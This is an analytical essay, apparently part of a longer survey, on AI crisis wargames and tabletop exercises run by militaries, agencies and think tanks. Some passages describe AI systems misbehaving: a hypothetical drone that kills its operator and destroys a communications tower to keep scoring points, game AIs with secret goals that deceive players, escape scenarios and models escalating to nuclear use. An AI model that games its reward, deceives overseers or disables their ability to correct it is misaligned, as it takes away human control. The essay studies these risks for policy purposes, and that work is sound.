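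The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 used a more conventional enemy. In April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for half a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026).

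The Army left with plans to test commercial AI tools quickly and to work out when AI agents might defend networks with less human oversight. It had asked vendors for existing AI tools that could help its defenders, so interest in buying them was almost certain. The discussion of oversight is more revealing. Giving defensive agents more freedom is a reasonable response to a fast human enemy, but it also lets an AI system do more harm if it malfunctions. Players have little reason to think much about that risk when the culprit in the scenario is foreign.

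#### AI as a stand-in for the enemy

Two wargames instead used AI as the opposing player. In *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an AI agent played China and attacked American military logistics. It first disrupted contractors the military depends on. When the US side kept defending a broad range of targets, the agent turned to undefended logistics software and corrupted the information people used to make decisions. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a game on Arctic defense in which defense attachés from NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia.

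In both exercises, the AI only stands in for a government, so the crisis comes from a rival state. Using AI as a player could still help with rogue AI. Nobody plays the agents in Robot Insurgency, but an agent like Red Kraken's, which found and used a gap in the defense, could test whether isolating a data center would work.

The obstacle is judging whether the agent behaves realistically. NSI asked the attachés and outside specialists on Russia to compare the AI's conduct with known patterns of Russian strategy. There are no known patterns of behavior for an AI system that has taken over infrastructure around the world. Designers could check that each of its actions was technically possible, but they would have to invent its aims.

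### Accidents and attacks on AI systems

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs with 119 players, including senior officials. They describe these as misuse exercises, although an accident sets off the crisis, so anyone counting scenarios by type has to decide whether to classify this one by its theme or by what triggers it.

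Players disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups. The second question depends partly on the first. If AI mainly speeds up work that skilled biologists could do anyway, a government can watch the few groups that have the skills. If it lets unskilled people make a weapon, there are too many possible suspects to watch, and restricting the models makes more sense. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in both cases, whether or not the release was deliberate.

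A simulation at the Munich Security Conference two years earlier used a similar scenario. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, reports that 24 senior leaders from security, health and technology responded to a fast-spreading pathogen engineered with AI.

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, simulated an attack on an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies took part in the four-hour exercise. A CISA official said it helped the agency and the companies learn whom to call when something goes wrong. This result is modest but solid, because the people who would make and receive those calls took part.

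CISA's second exercise tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Most of these programs have not done this, though Smith and colleagues suggested much the same for future runs of Robot Insurgency.

RAND also has a Business and Civil Society scenario, in which players act as leaders in those sectors and deal with challenges that arise from AI. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on observations from five RAND exercises, interviews and a literature review. They suggest that developers set up formal routes for escalating problems, and that smaller companies name an executive responsible for AI and keep a way for people to override AI systems. Insurers,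 investors and large customers could reward companies that take these steps. These measures would help with faults and attacks as well as with an AI that acts on its own, and companies could start on them before a cabinet agrees that there is a crisis.

RAND's Cyber Surprise is harder to classify. Girven listed it among the scenarios that did not yet have a report, but did not say who or what causes the surprise.

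| Exercise | Part that AI plays | Cause of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | The prize | Rival state |
| Army AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 | A weapon, and the proposed defense | Rival state |
| Red Kraken | Stand-in for China | Rival state |
| Playing the Adversary | Stand-in for Russia | Rival state |
| FlowGPT sessions | A tool for attackers | Criminals |
| CISA's first exercise | The target | Cyberattackers |
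| Viral Uplift | A tool for designing a virus | Accident, followed by states and groups seeking weapons |
| Business and Civil Society | A source of challenges for companies and society | No single culprit |
| Responding to the Unknown | A suspect | The AI itself or a foreign state |
| Ottawa workshop, Rogue ASI | The opponent | The AI itself |

### What recurs whatever the cause

Players repeatedly had to make decisions before they knew the basic facts. They could not tell whether a company had AGI in Two Moonshots, or how dangerous a model was in the FlowGPT sessions. The same thing happened in wargames about cyberattacks that did not involve AI, which were part of a project presented in CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. A chapter reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that players facing attacks by China and Russia held back because they were unsure who was responsible.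 One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

Players also struggled to identify the attacker when the attackers were states, so the attribution problem in Robot Insurgency is common to cyber crises in general. Even officials who doubt that an AI will escape control therefore have reason to accept the advice to improve ways of tracing attacks.

Governments also lacked information that companies had. Officials in Europe needed to know how FlowGPT behaved, players in Two Moonshots needed to check a company's claim, and the first CISA exercise was partly meant to find the right people to call. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among RAND's own scenarios, because CISA is a government agency with its own format and reasons for holding an exercise.

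Requests for a plan also recur, but they are weaker evidence because RAND's notetakers listen for them and almost anyone facing an unfamiliar crisis will want a plan. The requests become useful when they identify a particular decision, such as how much harm a cyber problem must cause before it becomes a national emergency.

Cooperation with rivals is another common problem. Officials in the FlowGPT sessions had to consider giving intelligence to potential adversaries, and pandemics also spread between rival countries. The need for China's help in Robot Insurgency is therefore not unique to rogue AI, but the relationship would have to change unusually suddenly. The committee might be preparing to retaliate against China one day and asking for its help the next.

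### What only a rogue AI brings out

In a rogue-AI scenario, players have no human adversary to bargain with or deter. States have leaders who can call off an attack, and criminals want money and fear prison. Even in a pandemic, where the virus cannot bargain, governments can deter people from making another. Players have no such leverage over an AI system that acts alone with unknown aims, which is why the participants in Ottawa and the players in Robot Insurgency both wanted to learn its motives.

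In a rogue-AI crisis, somebody also has to ask whether the defensive AI agents are trustworthy and whether the attacker could take them over. Officials at the Army exercise could treat their own agents as a remedy for the enemy's speed, so an official who had attended only that exercise would have had little reason to ask these questions before giving the agents more freedom.

A rogue AI is also an unusual target, because a government has to find and stop copies of a program, some of them on machines that hospitals or power companies need. This leads players to discuss national off switches and electromagnetic pulses. The open-weight turn of the FlowGPT sessions comes closest to this problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But those copies do nothing until a person uses them, so the police can still look for the users.

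Some of these points do not depend on superintelligence, though the Ottawa scenario might suggest they do. A fairly limited agent that copied itself across company networks would also raise the questions about off switches and trustworthy defenses, but on a small enough scale that a response might succeed. An exercise about such an agent would be more useful to officials than one about an opponent they cannot beat.

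### Reading the mix of scenarios

Most of the exercises in the table involve a crisis caused by people, and only two make the AI itself a suspect. This doesn't mean organizers fear human causes more. The Army's cyber defenders rehearse an attack by a foreign adversary because stopping one is their job. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their futures partly because governments had neglected the risks, and deliberately included some that might seem unlikely. An organizer who chooses scenarios that way will include rogue AI whether or not it is likely.

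The choice of a scenario shows that the organizer thought it worth a day of the participants' time. RAND's choice may also reflect its donors' interests. Its center on AGI receives gifts from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but that assurance may not cover the choice of a scenario, which comes before any findings.

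The public record is also incomplete, and it probably contains too many think-tank scenarios and too few of the ones that governments run for themselves. RAND's after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations, so if that means at least 200, the three reports describe at most a tenth of them. Think tanks usually want readers, but CISA kept the scenario for its first exercise private at the time, which Axios called standard practice for tabletops, and posted it only later.

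Leading AI companies are also rehearsing what would follow a catastrophe, according to *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, reports that the companies consider a cyberattack the most likely event, one that could cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. This description doesn't specify whether a person or an AI would cause the attack, so it doesn't show whether the companies' private exercises involve loss of control over AI.

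Lawson, a critic of cyber-doom predictions, objects that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat itself. His objection is right even when senior people attend, but it does not apply to the exercises' practical results. CISA's list of people to call is useful even if no one ever needs it for a catastrophe, and European governments could test a developer's claims for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

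RAND could make its exercises much easier to interpret by publishing a list of all its scenarios, with the number of runs of each and who asked for them. If officials kept choosing Robot Insurgency over Two Moonshots, that would be evidence about what worries them.

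## Games about the race to build advanced AI

Most exercises for officials start after something has gone badly wrong, so players never make the decisions that led to the crisis. People who work on AI safety and forecasting have designed games about those earlier decisions. Players run AI companies and governments that compete to build the most advanced AI, and when they lose control of it, it is usually because someone rushed. The two best-documented games are Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 tabletop exercise.

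### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with a free-form role-play in 2017 and turned it into a structured game in 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) say the game is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

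Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years and works roughly as follows.

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to at most two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Players can propose anything, from a safety treaty to a blockade of Taiwan.
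3. Teams also allocate their research capacity, which stands for researchers, data and computing power. They spend it on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. The tree includes safety techniques as well as more powerful AI, so a team that works on safety has less left for the race.
4. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using the teams' military, cyber and diplomatic strength, personal judgment and dice. Teams can keep their actions and research secret from one another.

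New AI products also create "concerns", such as misinformation, and global stability tends to fall if nobody deals with them. In one example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

A team that deploys radically transformative AI must roll dice to determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each one rolls, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. The facilitator usually asks for a roll even when the teams have agreed to go slowly and nobody has cheated, because the designers think that technical safety work and global governance could both still fail.

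#### Forty-three games from memory

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the designers have tried and failed to make it much shorter. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. They came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and similar organizations. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to.

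The lessons come from what the three facilitators remembered. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth researcher who had facilitated none of the games, gave each facilitator a document to refresh their memory of the ones they had run. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions about what the games had taught them, and the three met to group their answers into themes.

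This procedure is reasonable for collecting ideas, but it cannot reliably show how often something happened. People remember a nuclear war better than an uneventful treaty, and the facilitators had been comparing experiences for years before they wrote their separate lists. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened "often", readers cannot tell how many games that means.

#### What the facilitators saw

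When research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their research into capabilities. As they neared radically transformative AI, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI together on the last turn.

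In quite a few games, the team that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, because it expected the winner to dominate it permanently. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret. The best outcomes came from early agreements with strict verification. The facilitators came to believe that such agreements also had to guarantee the independence of whichever side lost the race.

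No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is better evidence than the findings about what happened "often", because even one team that waited would have been memorable. But it applies only to the final decision. Some teams paused earlier, before the technology was ready, and the facilitators recall that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they call that kind of caution "perhaps less realistic".

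Other findings reflect the players more than how real governments would behave. The facilitators report that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China, so this portrayal mostly shows how Western players imagine Chinese leaders would act. The facilitators also found that elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican usually disrupted agreements, but they acknowledge that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

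Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote them up, and that these three steer the story in particular directions, partly without meaning to. The three are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The game concentrates on large companies, although startups were producing some of the best AI systems by 2024. It is also designed so that companies race ahead and create problems unless a government acts early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly a result of the rules.

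### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. Its tabletop exercise begins partway through that story, in April 2027. By then, an American company has built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, involves 8 to 14 players, and has been run more than 30 times.

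*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version of the game that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, a leading company's management, its safety team, China, and the press and public. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays "Reality", meaning everyone else in the world, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

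#### Someone plays the AI

One player plays the AI systems, a role that neither Robot Insurgency nor Intelligence Rising has. At the start, this player rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, and the others don't learn the result. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes getting an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The other players can question and test the AI, but must decide whether to trust its answers.

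This makes the exercise better than Robot Insurgency at showing how people behave when an AI might be deceiving them. It is less useful for showing what a superintelligence could do, because a person has to invent the AI's plans, and Adler assumes that a real superintelligence would have better ideas. Organizers also partly choose how often the game ends badly when they decide what the dice rolls mean. If four of the six faces on a die gave the AI hostile goals, about two-thirds of games would begin with a hostile AI, however likely real systems are to be hostile.

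Players' beliefs can also enter the results through the odds assigned to events. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, played the safety teams, the press and the public in a game at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he explains that players estimated the chances of an important event, and the facilitator averaged their estimates to set the odds before rolling. A war over Taiwan got about even odds because the players thought it would be close. Naval officers might have given it quite different odds.

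#### Two games that ended well

In Labenz's game, the AI passed its safety tests, but it solved some problems in ways nobody could explain. He thought no test could establish whether it was safe in the time available, so he demanded a speed limit on development. The player running OpenAI refused because China would catch up. Some of the safety staff then took their concerns to Congress, which formed a committee that did little. China feared it would soon have no options left and went to war with the United States. When the war stalled, the president gave the AI control of the armed forces, and the AI won the war. The players learned only at the end that the AI was mostly benign.

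A second group played at the same conference. In *AI 92 behind the curve*, Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI, reports that this game also ended well, but only because the roll had given the AI excellent values. The players had agreed to a pause, but it was too loose to have worked. Mowshowitz came away thinking that leaders are even more strongly drawn to trusting their AI systems than expected. Each leader expects that the others will delegate to AI and that anyone who refuses will lose, so the AI does not have to trick anybody.

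Both games arguably involved a loss of control, even though nobody suffered from it. Once the AI commanded the military, the president could no longer reliably limit or stop it, and it was only luck that the AI had good intentions. Counting only catastrophic endings would miss this loss of control and how the AI gained its power, which in Labenz's game was through a presidential order.

The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes does not. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. Win-Win's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, adds that many of these games end with one person taking over the world. If that person rules through an obedient AI, the ending is an extreme case of misuse, which better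 control of the AI would not have prevented.

#### Players from government

The project's past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz heard that people somewhat like national security professionals had played once, and that the game had been "rather hopeful in key ways". This is a secondhand account of one game, but it is a reason for caution about games whose players mostly work on AI. People trained in crisis management might negotiate earlier, or they might know less about how an AI could deceive them.

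Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he wanted to put Intelligence Rising in front of people in Washington, especially in the Trump administration. Officials there had already tried something similar. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, started a series of planning meetings about AGI in the White House Situation Room in 2022. The participants played American and Chinese moves against each other to see how a race might develop. These meetings are the fullest test of a race game on real officials, but outsiders cannot examine them because the details are classified.

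### How the rules differ from the officials' exercises

| | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening situation | An attack has killed 26 people | Companies and governments are developing AI | A company has a superhuman programmer, and China has a copy |
| Players' roles | The US president's senior advisers | Two governments and two companies | Governments, a company, its safety team, the public and the AI |
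| What determines the AI's conduct | The script | A safety roll at deployment | A player with secret goals |
| Main cost of caution | Disrupted services and lost time | Research capacity | Time, while China catches up |
| How it ends | After a fixed second turn | A final roll and the facilitator's story | Players learn the AI's goals |

The race games start earlier than Robot Insurgency, so players can make decisions that it leaves out. A company can hide its research, a safety team can object, and a government can pay for tests or ignore them. Ministers in the FlowGPT sessions lacked information about a model, but in Intelligence Rising, players at the next table have that information and a reason to withhold it.

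The officials' exercises give a better picture of what a government can do, because some of their players know its powers first-hand. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team can write "nationalize the company" on a form, and the facilitator decides whether it works. Intelligence Rising also tends to end at the failed safety roll, when the facilitator narrates the disaster, so it skips early containment, as Robot Insurgency does. Players of the AI 2027 exercise can attempt containment if they become suspicious in time.

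### One turn of a race

Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising in Paris while a reporter from TIME watched. In the simulated year 2027, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator told them that under those conditions a catastrophe was only a matter of time. One team later deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

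A simplified turn shows how players can end up there without being reckless. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the game's. Suppose two companies are close to radically transformative AI. A company that races puts everything into capabilities and deploys now, with a 50 percent chance of failing the safety roll. A careful company does safety research first and deploys a turn later, with a 10 percent chance of failing. If only one company races, it deploys first and the game ends. A safe win alone is worth 1 point, a shared safe win is worth half a point to each company, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing.

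| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 19% | 0.405 |
| Race | Careful | 50% | 0.5 |
| Careful | Race | 50% | 0 |
| Race | Race | 75% | 0.125 |

The first row is 19 percent because both companies have to pass, and the chance of that is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one fails. If both race, the chance that both pass is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

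A scores more by racing whether B is careful (0.5 against 0.405) or races (0.125 against 0). B is in the same position, so both race, and a catastrophe is then three times as likely as a safe ending. Each company would have scored more than three times as much if both had been careful. An agreement would help, but each side would gain by secretly breaking it, which matches the defections the facilitators observed.

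This result depends heavily on the scoring. If each company loses a full point in a catastrophe, A's expected scores, in the order of the table, become 0.215, 0, −0.5 and −0.625. A then does better by being careful, whatever B does. Both companies slow down, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 19 percent without a treaty, a new safety technique or any change in how much safety slows a company down.

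So a rule that safety measures slow development makes loss of control likely only if players also regard defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe. In a game with winners and losers, some players will, because they fail to win either way. Having to finish in an afternoon probably adds to the effect, since a team that waits on the last turn may gain nothing from it.

### The dispute over the rules

The designers can reply that real companies and governments also fear defeat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a state could see a rival's radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence, and would then have little reason to accept defeat rather than gamble on safety. Many of their players also discussed the risks during the game but deployed anyway. This is some evidence that competition can override good intentions, at least among people who are playing a role and won't face the consequences.

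In 2019 and 2020, the game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to surprise players. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than they had thought likely. This supports the game's technology tree but not its rules about competition, since AI could advance quickly whether or not safety work slows a company down.

The AI Futures Project defends its starting point on similar grounds. It argues that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates AI research, and that no company's security will be good enough to keep China out in the near future. If the game began earlier, players would spend its four hours on a period when the designers expect governments to do little.

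Critics object that these premises largely determine how the games turn out. TIME notes that the people behind Intelligence Rising expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it very likely to be dangerous, and that the rules build in these views. If they are wrong, the game's stories have little to do with reality. The writer Robert Wright raises a narrower doubt with Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution. Players race so desperately because they assume that AI will cross a threshold and then improve explosively, which would make a lead of a few months decisive. If progress is more gradual, a company or country in second place can wait without falling decisively behind. Labenz replies that most people in the field don't consider the explosive version certain, but think it possible enough to take seriously.

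Players have also complained about the umpiring. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* quotes a participant in an AI Futures game who wanted a trustworthy response to creative strategies, but found that the result depended on the quick decisions a game master had time to make. This matters most for unusual attempts to stay in control, because a facilitator who believes containment is hopeless will probably give a clever containment plan poor odds.

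The designers answer much of this by saying that they are mainly teaching. TIME reports that the moderators in Paris wanted to convey urgency and readily admitted that the game predicts the future badly. A rule that exaggerates the pressure to race can still teach players to recognize that pressure. But the endings are poor evidence that a race leads to disaster, because the designers built the pressure and the dice into the rules.

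Sullivan, who worries about misaligned AI as much as many of the designers do, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and a vigorous effort to win, since the purpose of winning is to have AI that works for the country. If he is right, a team that skips safety research has not pulled ahead, because it cannot rely on what it has built. A version of Intelligence Rising that reflected his view would make untested systems unreliable well before the final roll, so a careless team might lose a war or a market and fall behind a more careful rival.

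## Military wargames about machine speed and unintended escalation

In the race games, control fails because an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it. Military analysts have an older worry called unintended escalation, in which a crisis grows more violent although no side's leaders chose that outcome. This can happen even when every machine works as intended. Escalation may begin with an accident, such as a fault that launches a missile. It may also begin with a deliberate act that looks more threatening to the other side than it was meant to, as when a navy sends ships to protect a convoy and its rival thinks they are preparing to attack.

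Speed makes both more dangerous, because leaders have less time to explain themselves or call something off. Suppose two autonomous weapons systems watch each other and respond every five seconds, and in each exchange there is a 1 percent chance that one of them misreads the other and does something more violent. A commander who needs ten minutes to understand the situation and step in will arrive after 120 exchanges. The chance of at least one escalation by then is

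$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70.$$

If officers took two minutes to approve each response, there would be only five exchanges in those ten minutes, and the chance would be about 5 percent. This example uses invented numbers and the same error rate at both speeds, so all of the extra danger comes from the faster pace.

### RAND's game with autonomous forces

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. The forces included autonomous systems, and the human players decided how much freedom to give them.

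Players used those settings to signal resolve. As in nuclear strategy, a commander who has given up the chance to hold fire is harder to bluff. But the same settings remove the pause in which somebody might notice a mistake. The RAND team reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, although no machine turned against its operators. The players had chosen the settings themselves, and each decision made sense on its own.

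The team also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a warship's crew may slow down and switch off their targeting radar to give an opponent a chance to back down, but a system built to find targets might detect only that the ship has become easier to hit.

The team also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because an attack on a crewed ship kills people and makes retaliation likely, while a country can lose a drone without retaliating. Yet they found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These two findings are in some tension, which a single game can't resolve.

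RAND's game also can't show that speed caused the escalation, because that would require control groups with slower machines. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to that standard with a quasi-experimental wargame on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that had 580 players. RAND's game does show one plausible way that sensible orders can lead to an unwanted fight, and the arithmetic above supports it regardless of who was playing. RAND's recommendation to evaluate new weapons for their potential to escalate a crisis is sound however common the problem turns out to be.

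In a more recent game at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, the problem arose in a defensive system. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account, describes the game, which a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played in Washington in the fall of 2025.

The participants played senior Chinese military leaders in a fictional crisis over Taiwan, set in May 2026, that came to the brink of all-out war. The game addressed the concern that an AI-enabled defensive system could make a military crisis escalate out of control. This case is useful to rehearse because governments tend to regard defensive systems as the safe ones to give more autonomy, as the US Army's executives and officers did in their exercise. But the organizers scripted the crisis, so the game can't show how likely such a crisis is.

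### The drone that attacked its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy missile sites, according to the society's published account. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone lost points when the operator refused a strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to refuse strikes.

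News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and he added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story probably spread so widely because a named officer with a relevant job title had told it as something that happened, and because people already knew the plot from films. It also reached the press just as prominent AI scientists and executives were publicly warning about human extinction. AI researchers recognized the mechanism, since systems trained to earn points do sometimes find ways to score that their designers never intended.

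The mechanism is easy to write down. Suppose the drone finds $N$ sites and the operator refuses a share $r$ of the strikes. Obeying earns $N(1-r)$ points. Silencing the operator earns $N$ points, minus whatever penalty $P$ the trainers have set, so it pays whenever

$$rN > P.$$

A penalty for killing the operator doesn't protect the tower, because $P$ is still zero for destroying it. All this assumes that the drone is allowed to fire when it receives no instructions. If it needed approval before each strike, it would earn no points by silencing the operator. The story therefore depends on a design choice that a careful engineer would avoid, although armed forces do have a reason to let drones act without contact, since an enemy may jam their communications.

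The story provides no evidence about what any drone has done. It also describes a different danger from the one in RAND's game, because the drone in the story fights the person correcting it.

### Language models as national leaders

Since then, researchers have begun to have language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders in crisis games. League and Dawson point out that models can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human players manage dozens in months. The results apply mostly to models that advise leaders. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects that people in the large nuclear states will usually keep the final say over the use of force, but a tired official who always follows a model's advice is in practice letting the model decide.

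*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describe games in which models played against one another. George Mason University's National Security Institute instead put a model into games with people, first in a Taiwan crisis described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) and then in the Arctic game with NATO attachés.

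| Experiment | Models | Runs | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base | 150: ten for each model in each of three scenarios | 27 listed actions, including messages |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 listed actions |
| Jaffer and Jones | GPT-4 | One game, three turns | Written recommendations and a list of 21 responses |
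| NSI's Arctic game | ChatGPT 4.0 | One game, five turns | Packages of actions in the model's own words |

#### Eight nations and an escalation score

In each simulation by Rivera and colleagues, eight fictional nations ran on the same model. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. The simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. Each turn, a nation's model wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model summarized the consequences for everyone. The prompts told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

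The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$. The scores were −2 for de-escalation, 0 for status-quo actions, 4 for military posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario with no prior attack, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its military. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat rarely did. Nuclear actions were only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but with eight nations acting for two weeks, that averaged 1.2 per simulation.

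The score can also mislead. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 committed no violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more actions, and fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. Anyone choosing a model for military advice would want nuclear strikes reported separately.

GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm, escalated far more than the others. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and the reason it generated for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Random choice among 27 actions would produce any given one about 4 percent of the time, so the 7 percent rate may reflect near-random choice more than aggression. Rivera and colleagues call their work an illustrative proof of concept, and AI companies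 have long since replaced all of these models.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had AI models lead two rival nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning all-out attacks on the other side's homeland. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

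The simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and the rival could not tell that this was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
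| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table records outcomes, which sometimes differed from the models' choices because of accidents. GPT-5.2 has the highest figure in the last column, but it never chose strategic war. Accidents pushed two of its already extreme choices to the top of the scale. Gemini's single case was deliberate.

League and Dawson write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Both figures could be right, because Payne's percentages for tactical use are given by leadership role. Each model filled 14 roles, and the percentages amount to 32 of the 42 roles. With two roles per game, at least one tactical strike could have occurred in anywhere from 16 to all 21 games.

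GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in about one in six roles in open-ended games and in all eight roles in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with deadlines. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Still, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it very restrained.

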